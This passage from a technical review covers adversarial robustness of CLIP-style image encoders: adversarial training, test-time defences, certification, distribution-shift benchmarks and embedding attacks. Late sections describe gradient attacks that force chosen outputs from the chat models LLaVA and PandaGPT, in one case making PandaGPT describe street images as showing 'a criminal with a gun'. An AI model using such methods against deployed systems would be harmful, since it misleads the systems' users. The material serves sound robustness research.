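\min_f\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert f(x_i+\delta)-f_0(x_i)\rVert^2
$$

FARE uses the squared distance from embedding matching but maximizes it, to find the change that moves an image's embedding furthest from its original position. It trains the encoder to undo that movement. If this worked perfectly for a photograph, no change within the budget could make its embedding match another class.

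Both methods take little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues trained each version for two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. They tested these versions with the first two searches of AutoAttack. The first column gives the budget used in training, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder (2024) | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other sets, unaltered | 13 other sets, 2/255 | 13 other sets, 4/255 |
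|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

These figures are out of date, but they show the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On the 13 other sets, the versions trained at 4/255 lose 12 points (FARE) or 19 points (TeCoA) of ordinary accuracy. In return, they correctly label about a third of the photographs when these are altered within a budget of 4/255. The losses vary widely between sets. On a set of car models, TeCoA's ordinary accuracy falls from 77.9% to 37.9%, and FARE's to 63.8%.

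The ranking also depends on the budget. On ImageNet, TeCoA trained at 2/255 is slightly better than TeCoA trained at 4/255 when the test allows 2/255, but seven points worse when the test allows 4/255. Results at a single budget would not show this change, so a tester should report results for the whole series of budgets.

An average can also hide the fact that a model ignores the images in one of the test sets. One of the 13 sets, PCAM, has two classes of medical image, so guessing gives about 50%. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on the unaltered images and 50.2% at both budgets, apparently because it gives nearly every image the same label, whether or not the image has been altered. Without PCAM, its average at 4/255 is 31.0% and TeCoA's is 30.9%, so nearly all of FARE's small lead in the table comes from PCAM.

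The search used for testing should be stronger than the one used for training, because a model may learn to resist only the search it trained on. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), for example, trains with searches of 2 or 10 steps and tests with 100-step PGD, a search that uses another loss, and AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues got much better results in 2025. In *Double Visual Defense*, they trained a model called ΔCLIP on altered images from the start instead of adding a short stage of such training at the end. They used about 5.8 billion training samples from the web and searched for a misleading version of each image in two to four steps. The budget was 4/255 for most of the training and 8/255 in the last stage. The largest model took about a week to train on a cluster of Google's TPU chips.

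Wang and colleagues also retested the older encoders. Each pair of figures below shows accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Car models | Satellite images (EuroSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% / 42.5% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% / 35.4% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
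| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP keeps four fifths of its ordinary accuracy under a budget that reduces the original CLIP's accuracy to zero. On car models, it loses less than four points. On satellite images, it does worse than both older methods, so its resistance does not extend to all kinds of images.

ΔCLIP has the same type of image encoder as ImageBind, a ViT-H/14, but takes larger images. The OpenCLIP version that ImageBind uses is 78.0% accurate on unaltered ImageNet images, so resistance may lower accuracy by only about three points. This is a rough estimate because the two models also differ in their training data.

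ΔCLIP is larger than the TeCoA and FARE encoders and learned from far more varied images, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap between them. The robust accuracies come from 1,000 images per set, which gives a margin of error of about three points either way, much smaller than ΔCLIP's lead of 17.5 points over TeCoA. The test used only the first two searches of AutoAttack, so the 60.0% is an upper bound that the other two searches, or an independent group, could still lower.

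### Defences that act when an image arrives

Other researchers leave the encoder unchanged and process each image before labelling it. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) introduced such a defence for CLIP, called test-time counterattack (TTC), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They found that weak random noise moves the embeddings of PGD-altered images unusually little, so TTC first adds such noise and measures how far the embedding moves. If it moves by less than 20% of its length, TTC runs its own gradient search, which changes the image by up to 4 grey levels per colour value to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was.

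The scores below are averages over 16 sets of images, using 10 steps of PGD. TTE, an older method, combines the results for nine flipped and cropped copies of the image.

| Method | Unaltered | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| TTE | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| TTC | 59.8% or 56.0% | 39.2% | 20.6% |

TTC has two values for unaltered images because it uses more steps against the larger budget. In the first row, changing each colour value by at most one grey level is enough to reduce the original CLIP's accuracy to 2.7%.

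The comparison between TeCoA and TTC is unfair to TeCoA. The search had full access to TeCoA's encoder, but for TTC it attacked plain CLIP and ignored the counterattack. The resulting 39.2% is therefore only a loose upper bound on TTC's robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues state their assumption that the attack does not account for the counterattack, and they accept that an adapted attack might defeat their method.

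To adapt the search, a tester could apply the remedies of Athalye and colleagues. At each step, the program would run TTC on the current image, compute the encoder's gradient at the image TTC returns, and use that gradient to update the current image. Because TTC starts from random noise, the program would average the gradient over several runs. The tester has to compute the final score with the complete defence and new noise.

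*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), a later defence, shows what can go wrong when the search isn't adapted to the defence. It flips and rotates the received image to make five copies, then compares their embeddings with the original embedding. If the differences all point in a similar direction, it uses that direction to correct the embedding. The printed formula seems to move the embedding away from those of the copies, so the sign is worth checking when reimplementing it.

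With a budget of 4/255, ATAC's average accuracy across 13 sets of images is 80.9% on altered images but only about 60.2% on unaltered ones. For Country211, a set of photographs sorted by country, the figures are 65.6% and 16.5%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so the 80.9% describes only these particular altered images. If the score counted only photographs that the classifier also labels correctly without changes, it could be at most about 60.2%.

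The search uses the right label to decide which way to move the embedding, so the direction of the change probably contains information about that label that the defence can recover. Su and Balogh say that ATAC exploits a flaw in searches that move away from the right label without aiming for a particular wrong one. They claim only "nontrivial" robustness against adaptive attacks, though more than other test-time defences achieve.

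Among newer defences, *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a gain of 52 points over the original CLIP at 1/255, again assuming that the attacker does not know about the defence. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) builds on TTC by using several views of each image. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) argues that defences with fixed settings fail against attacks stronger than those settings allow for. In its tests, TTE fell below 10% at 4/255 and to nearly zero at 16/255.

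These methods also make testing slow. Su and Balogh found that labelling 1,000 images took 3.6 seconds with plain CLIP, 21 seconds with TTC and 916 seconds with R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompt for each image. At those speeds, the forward passes alone in a 100-step search on 1,000 images would take six minutes with plain CLIP and more than 25 hours with R-TPT. A slow defence may therefore keep a high score partly because few people have the computing time to test it thoroughly.

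Much of this research still uses the CLIP encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. ATAC and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* both use one of the smaller ones. Their scores do not show how newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder would perform, so a tester has to run the search on those models.

### Proving that no error exists

A search can only bound robust accuracy from above. A certificate bounds it from below, by proving for a given photograph that no change within the budget alters the label. For the same classifier and the same budget,

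$$
\text{share with a certificate}\ \le\ R(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \text{share with no error found}
$$

Photographs with neither a certificate nor a known error remain undecided.

For large networks, a common way to get certificates is randomised smoothing. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, labels each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the encoder gives that label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, with *p* above one half and a noise level of σ. The majority vote then keeps its label under every change whose Euclidean length is less than

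$$
r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)
$$

This is the formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with *p* = 1 − μ. It was only an estimate for the original classifier, but for the majority vote it is a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape.

The noise test on ImageBind illustrates the gap between the two bounds. At σ = 0.3, the results imply that the nearest error is at least 0.56 from a photograph if the boundary is flat. The same results certify this distance for the majority vote, with 95% confidence for each photograph. A typical altered image is about 1.73 from its original, so the certificate rules out errors within about a third of that distance but doesn't show whether there are any in the rest.

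The search attacked ImageBind without the added noise, so the altered images do not show that the majority vote fails at 1.73. Most of them returned to the right label under noise of only 0.03, so the vote might label many of them correctly. A search for the vote's errors would need to average over the noise.

Certificates of this kind are much less useful for L∞ budgets. A budget of 4/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 6.09. A certificate with σ = 0.3 would cover all of them only if the encoder mislabelled at most about one noisy copy in 10⁹¹, and nobody could verify a rate that low by counting. Stronger noise would lower the required share of correct labels but would hide the picture. In 2020, Croce and Hein wrote that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the budget was large.

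### Models that write free text

The checks above depend on a clear definition of an error. A classifier with a fixed list of names provides one, but a general-purpose model has no single task on which to count errors. *Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on large language models, argues that research has moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. It adds that progress was slow even on small changes to images, often because of poor evaluations.

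Chat models also use these CLIP encoders to process images, and this difficulty already appears there. Wang and colleagues tried to make the chat model LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, using a budget of 16/255. The attack succeeded in 26.7% of cases with a TeCoA encoder and 65.0% with a FARE encoder. This gap may overstate TeCoA's safety, because TeCoA also led to worse descriptions of the pictures, and any irrelevant answer counted as a successful defence. They therefore also scored how well each answer described the picture.

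## Comparing the result with fixed benchmark sets

ImageBind's 99.38% comes from Imagenette, an easy set. Researchers have built harder fixed sets to measure how well a classifier performs under distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later given. These sets have exposed many errors in CLIP-type models, but most are of a different kind from the errors a gradient search finds.

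### Building a harder set

Most of these sets reuse class names from ImageNet but change the pictures, so a tester can compare a model's accuracy before and after the change. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to make the test, and natural if the images are unmodified.

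ImageNet-C is the best-known synthetic set. It contains ImageNet's validation photographs altered with noise, blur, simulated weather such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths. These changes can be far more visible than those in the ImageBind test, but they do not depend on the model being tested.

ImageNetV2 is a natural set, made by repeating the collection of ImageNet's validation photographs. The two sets differ because the crowdsourcing went slightly differently. People label both about equally well. But most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

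Three other sets contain images that differ more obviously from those in ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains art and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. ObjectNet contains photographs of real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

ImageNet-A contains labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that one network, ResNet-50, mislabelled. As in the altered-image test, a model's errors determine which images are included, but the set then stays the same for every other model. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while among more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard mainly for networks no more accurate than ResNet-50.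 A stored collection of images altered to mislead ImageBind would probably have the same weakness when used to test other encoders.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists the accuracy of two small CLIP models on six of these sets. Both use a ViT-B/32 image encoder, but one was trained on OpenAI's private data and the other on the public LAION-400M collection.

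| Set | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ObjectNet | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 31.4% | 21.6% |

The two models are within half a point of each other on ImageNet, but OpenAI's is ten points better on ImageNet-A and seven points worse on sketches. A tester who used only one of these sets could rank either model first, depending on the set. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2024) likewise found that models with similar ImageNet accuracy differed in their types of mistakes and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

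These scores are old. OpenAI's small model averages 51.1% over the six sets, while Meta's Perception Encoder, from 2025, averages 86.6% on fixed sets of this kind. The two averages may not cover exactly the same sets, but that could hardly explain a gap of 35 points. As scores approach the maximum, the sets become less useful for telling the best models apart.

### Effective robustness

A higher score on ImageNetV2 doesn't show on its own that a model handles the shift better, because models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on ImageNetV2 too. Among 78 standard networks trained on ImageNet, Taori and colleagues found an almost perfect relation between the two scores. They therefore compare each model with the accuracy that this relation predicts:

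$$
\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)
$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy on the ordinary set and acc₂ the accuracy on the shifted set. The baseline β(*x*) is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with ordinary accuracy *x*. The difference ρ is the model's effective robustness. To find β, the researchers fit a straight line to the standard models after rescaling both accuracies:

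$$
\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=a\,\text{logit}(x)+b \qquad\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}
$$

Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.75 and *b* = −0.25. These two values are invented, but the accuracies in the table come from an example by Taori and colleagues.

| Model | Ordinary set | Shifted set | Drop | Expected on the shifted set | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 68.8% | +6.2 points |
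| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 80.2% | −4.2 points |

Model A's accuracy on the shifted images is higher than expected from its ordinary accuracy, and model B's is lower than expected. Model B still labels slightly more of the shifted images correctly, so a user who only wants the fewest errors would choose it.

A technique can raise ρ by making the model less accurate overall, so the researchers also define relative robustness, τ, as the change in shifted accuracy that the technique produces. A technique that raises ρ in this way has a negative τ, and a useful technique must make both values positive.

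In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported that every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models. The CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven naturally shifted sets by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points instead of 12. A year earlier, Taori and colleagues had found that only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

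*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet made them less robust, though still clearly more robust than networks trained on ImageNet alone.

### Where CLIP's advantage comes from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so the 2021 results did not show which difference mattered. Fang and colleagues considered five: the number of training images, their variety, captions in training, written class names in testing, and the contrastive loss. They could rule out the number of images because, in earlier experiments, training on a random part of a dataset had lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

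To test whether captions explain the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Varying the written class names in more than a hundred ways did not explain the advantage either. Some variations appeared to raise effective robustness, but only because they lowered accuracy, and replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Other models trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet showed little or no gain.

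The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the variety of its training images. Fang and colleagues trained an encoder on about 15 million Flickr images without using the accompanying text. They then taught it ImageNet's classes with the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one class name. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, so varied images seem to produce most of CLIP's advantage. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images without labelling them by hand.

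Varied data could also help simply by including near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model correctly labelled 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of those with no similar image there. These duplicates can explain very little of the overall score, though. If removing them lowered accuracy on that 3.1% of sketches from 69% to 35%, the score for the whole set would fall by only about one percentage point.

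Images that resemble a test image without copying it might matter more. For each test image, the researchers used another CLIP model's embeddings to measure its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one, then retrained CLIP from scratch, so that its training data was no closer to the test set than an ImageNet classifier's.

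| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of LAION-400M plus ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect a standard ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy to score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The retrained CLIP scored 44.8%, so its effective robustness was still about 31 points. Removing the similar images lowered the score by 5.4 points, or about 15% of the original advantage. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, removing the images close to each set changed the score on that set by less than half a point.

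This result supports the explanation by Fang and colleagues and rules out near-copies as the main cause. It doesn't show that CLIP can recognise sketches without having seen any, because the procedure removed dog sketches that resembled a test sketch of a dog but left photographs of other dogs and sketches of other things in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) went further and trained CLIP on a version of LAION that contained only natural images. Answering questions about leakage by retraining takes a lot of computing. The study's roughly 28 small CLIP models took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

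### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

ImageNet-A and several other shifted sets reflect the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, so they may miss errors that are typical of CLIP. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a set called CounterAnimal to find such errors. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background form the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the "hard" group. The set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

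The selected model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Other CLIP models showed the same pattern:

| Image encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
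| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |

The ViT-H/14 in the fifth row is probably the encoder inside ImageBind. It mislabels about a quarter of the hard photographs, even though they are unaltered. Larger encoders did better, and so did encoders trained on carefully filtered data such as DataComp-1B. More data of the same quality did not consistently help.

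Wang and colleagues also report that ImageNet classifiers were more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP was, contrary to the results on older sets. This comparison is unfair to CLIP because the photographs were selected for its errors, and such a set tends to be hardest for the model used to select it and for related models. They acknowledge that their procedure is deliberately biased towards finding CLIP's weaknesses. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, since a network trained on ImageNet was used to select its photographs, so neither set shows which kind of model is more robust in general.

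Later studies dispute that the backgrounds cause the errors. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a method called OCCAM, which isolates the object from its background before labelling it. Removing the influence of backgrounds left the gap almost unchanged in some models, at around 10% for one and 6% for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) instead attributes the errors to differences in viewpoint, differences in the animal's size in the picture, and confusion between similar species. These may vary with the background. For example, a vulture usually has its wings spread in the sky but not in a tree. The drop in accuracy is real, but a collection of natural photographs can rarely isolate its cause.

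### Distortions unlike anything on the web

Another problem is that web-scale training data already contains the kinds of distortion that older benchmark sets introduced. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images in LAION that resembled those in ImageNet-C. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with such images. Models' scores on it also differ less than they used to, and their average accuracy stays near or above 60%.

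Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small images of similar colour. Glitched shifts horizontal strips and colour channels, and Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent line segments. Geometric Shapes and Stickers cover parts of the object, while Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. Each distortion has five strengths, and the researchers set the highest so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

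LAION-C contains 131,040 distorted images made from 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "boat". To check that these images were less familiar to the models than those in ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to measure each set's statistical distance from LAION. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

A classifier could score low because the distortions had made the object unrecognizable. To check for this, the researchers took one large encoder, a ViT-H already trained on LAION-2B and ImageNet, and trained it further on distorted training images.

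| Images | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The right column shows that most of the images still contain enough information to be classified correctly. It also shows how much leakage could inflate the scores. Training the model on the same six distortions raises its average score across them from 57% to 88%, so LAION-C will lose its value as a benchmark if developers use it for training.

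Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best of the 58 vision models they evaluated matched or beat the best person on most distortions, and did far better on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. People still beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. Models and people often made errors on different images, so equal scores did not mean they recognised objects in the same way.

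The distortions solve the leakage problem because they are unlike ordinary photographs, but this also makes it less clear what the scores imply for ordinary use. For example, a model that correctly classifies images altered with stickers and mosaics may still mislabel a photograph of a polar bear on grass.

### Generated and edited images

Image generators offer a middle ground between collecting photographs and changing pixels by gradient descent. A tester describes a scene in words, such as "a plate in a swimming pool", and the generator draws it. The tester can then change what the image shows, such as an object's setting or material, which isn't possible when each pixel can change by only a few grey levels.

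ImageNet-D is a fixed set of this kind, with images generated by a diffusion model. It has 113 classes, and part of it shows objects in unexpected settings. *Concept Regions Matter* describes a newer set, COVAR, in which the background, viewpoint and size of each object vary systematically, and compares 18 CLIP models on it. This design addresses the problem with CounterAnimal, where several properties of the photographs changed together.

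LANCE, a method from 2023, edits existing photographs. A language model changes one detail of a photograph's caption, and an image generator changes the photograph to match. If the classifier's label changes after the edit, the tester can attribute the change to that detail more easily than when comparing labels for two unrelated photographs.

An image generator may produce the wrong object or change more than the tester intended, so people have to check the labels. Some generators also rely on CLIP, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues note of DALL-E 2. If such a generator makes the same error as the classifier in interpreting a description, the test may not reveal it.

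Fixed benchmarks can also measure worst-case accuracy on natural images. Taori and colleagues used two sets of video clips in which neighbouring frames look alike to people. A model passes a clip only if it correctly labels all of the roughly 20 frames around a chosen one. Like robust accuracy, this score counts one error on a nearby image as a failure, but the variations come from the video, so the test needs no gradient.

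### Does one result predict the other?

The largest study described here, by Taori and colleagues, found almost no relation between robust accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts, which suggests that testers need to measure both. The researchers evaluated 204 ImageNet models and measured how far accuracy fell under projected gradient descent, with L∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and two Euclidean budgets. They then compared each model's effective robustness under these attacks with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Excluding standard models, the correlation was −0.05 for these attacks and 0.24 for image corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

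If the 126 models count as independent, a measured correlation of −0.05 is compatible with a true value between about −0.22 and 0.13. Even the correlation of 0.24 for the corruptions would explain only about 6% of the variation. On ImageNetV2, resisting the search therefore brings no visible benefit beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Raw scores may still be related, because effective robustness removes the influence of ordinary accuracy.

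Other shifts gave different results, as the following averages and single cases for models with adversarial training show.

| Shifted set | Models | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | Average of several | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | Average of several | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| ImageNet-R (renderings) | One model with feature denoising | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

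These models lost less accuracy than expected on video frames, plausibly because neighbouring frames differ only slightly. But the training had lowered their accuracy so much that ordinary versions of the same networks still did better. The model with feature denoising, an extra step that removes noise from the network's internal signals, did label more renderings correctly than its ordinary version. Taori and colleagues warn that averages over many synthetic changes can hide individual changes that predict a particular natural shift.

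High scores on shifted sets do not guarantee any resistance to a gradient search. CLIP had the highest effective robustness on natural shifts of any model of its time, but its accuracy falls to zero under a perturbation budget of 4/255.

The 2020 study predates CLIP and covers classifiers trained mainly on ImageNet, so the correlation could differ among newer encoders. Anyone who claims that adversarial training makes a CLIP model more reliable in general should also test the model on natural distribution shifts.

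### Practical differences

The two kinds of test also differ in what a tester needs to run them and in how long the results stay useful.

| | Fixed set | Gradient search | Generated or edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Average accuracy on the chosen images | Worst case near each photograph | Usually an average, or a worst case if the tester keeps trying descriptions |
| Images | The same for every model | New for every model | The same only if the tester stores and shares them |
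| Access to the model | Outputs are enough | Weights, for exact gradients | Outputs are enough |
| Cost | One forward pass per image | Often thousands of forward and backward passes per photograph | Generation and human checks, then one forward pass per image |
| Leakage into training data | Likely for published sets | Unlikely for the altered versions, though the original photographs can leak | Unlikely at first, more likely after publication |
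| Saturation | Scores approach the maximum | Ordinary encoders score 0%, but the tester can change the budget | The tester can generate harder scenes |
| Comparison between laboratories | Easy with the same class names, text and cropping | Requires the same budget and equally strong searches | Easy with shared images, difficult without them |

Altering images by gradient descent takes far more computation per image than labelling a fixed benchmark set. Matching five Imagenette photographs to nine targets each, at 3,000 steps per search, takes more forward passes than labelling all 131,040 images in LAION-C.

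Fixed images also make small differences between models easier to detect. Suppose two models score 60% and 63% on 4,368 images. If each had labelled a separate random sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point. If both label the same images, and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of these images, the standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{d-(0.63-0.60)^2}{4{,}368}}
$$

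With *d* = 15%, this is about 0.6 points. Two laboratories can make a similar paired comparison of robust accuracy if they start from the same photographs and use equally strong searches.

Something like leakage can also occur in the gradient test, when a model has trained on images from a similar search. The tester can then switch to a stronger search, whereas the maker of a leaked fixed set has to collect new images.

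### Failures that need no gradient

A search limited to small pixel changes cannot put a polar bear on grass, turn a chair upside down or write a word on a wall. A model that resists every change within that limit could therefore still fail on all of these. People outside a laboratory can also make such changes without access to the model's weights.

Misleading text is a particular problem for vision-language classifiers, because they learned to match pictures with words and many pictures on the web contain writing. An image encoder may respond to the word "church" on a poster much as it responds to a church. *From What to How* (2025) looked for such cases by identifying internal components of CLIP that contributed to confident answers more than expected, and then inspecting by hand what those components responded to. The search found over 220 failures of four recurring types:

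- writing in the image,
- class names with two meanings, such as "crane",
- compound names such as "Egyptian cat", where part of the name can match other things,
- visual features that often accompany an object but are not part of it.

*From What to How* estimated how often a true picture of a class scores higher than a misleading one. CLIP did better than ordinary linear classifiers when the misleading picture contained an accompanying feature, but much worse when it contained writing or matched another meaning of the class name. Larger models made fewer of these errors. More detailed class descriptions also helped, especially when the picture contained writing.

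Standard sets based on ImageNet are poorly suited to finding these failures because their makers did not choose the photographs for misleading text. A tester can make a small set with a camera and a printer. Imagenette's ten classes give 90 pairs of an object and a wrong class name. The tester photographs each object with the wrong name on a sheet of paper, and again with a blank sheet in the same place. If the classifier's label changes only when the name is present, the writing caused the error. If it also changes with the blank sheet, the paper may have hidden too much of the object.

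## Judging whether the failures matter outside the test

The altered images in the ImageBind test are harder to use than a sheet of paper with a wrong word on it, which anyone can hold up. The search that produces them needs the model's weights, which an attacker outside the test may not have. The model also has to receive the exact pixel values that the search produced, and compression or a camera may change them. However, one altered image can mislead several systems if they share an encoder.

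### Systems built on the same encoder

Training an image encoder is expensive, so many developers take a public one and add a component that uses its embeddings, such as a classifier or an image generator. An altered image whose embedding closely matches a target's can cause errors in any of these components, so the person altering the image doesn't need to know which one will be used.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested this on ImageBind six months before Salman and colleagues published their test. They paired 100 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen labels and ran projected gradient descent for 7,500 steps at several fixed perturbation budgets.

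| Largest change (grey levels) | Mean similarity to the target label | Images that got the target label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 16 | 0.96 | 100% |

The similarity between an unaltered photograph and its own label averaged only 0.29. With a budget of 4/255, an altered photograph matched a wrong label about three times as closely as an unaltered one matched the right label. All 100 searches succeeded at that budget, so the search would probably fail on at most about 3% of similar photographs (95% confidence). This independent result comes from a test with a fixed budget, which the Imagenette test lacked.

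The altered photographs also caused errors in BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. A separate classifier gave the target label to 64% of the pictures generated from altered photographs and the original label to none. Only 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs got the right label. When the same classifier labelled the altered photographs directly, it gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% of the unaltered ones, and gave none of them the target label. The alteration hardly affected this classifier because it has its own weights and doesn't use ImageBind's embeddings.

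Zhang and colleagues altered thermal images of street scenes to match the phrase "A criminal with a gun". PandaGPT, a chat model that reads ImageBind embeddings, then described the images, and GPT-4o judged whether each description mentioned anything unsafe. The descriptions did for 68% of the altered images according to the results table (64% in the body of the paper) and for none of the originals. This measure is loose, since a description could count as unsafe without mentioning a gun.

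A wrong label does not guarantee these wider effects. In another experiment, a search without gradients stopped once ImageBind assigned the wrong label, which happened for 98% of the images. None of the pictures that BindDiffusion generated from the resulting embeddings got the target label. When the search continued and the mean similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.37, 38% of the pictures got the target label. A tester who wants to know whether other components are at risk should therefore run those components rather than infer the risk from the classifier's labels.

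### Chat models that read patch features

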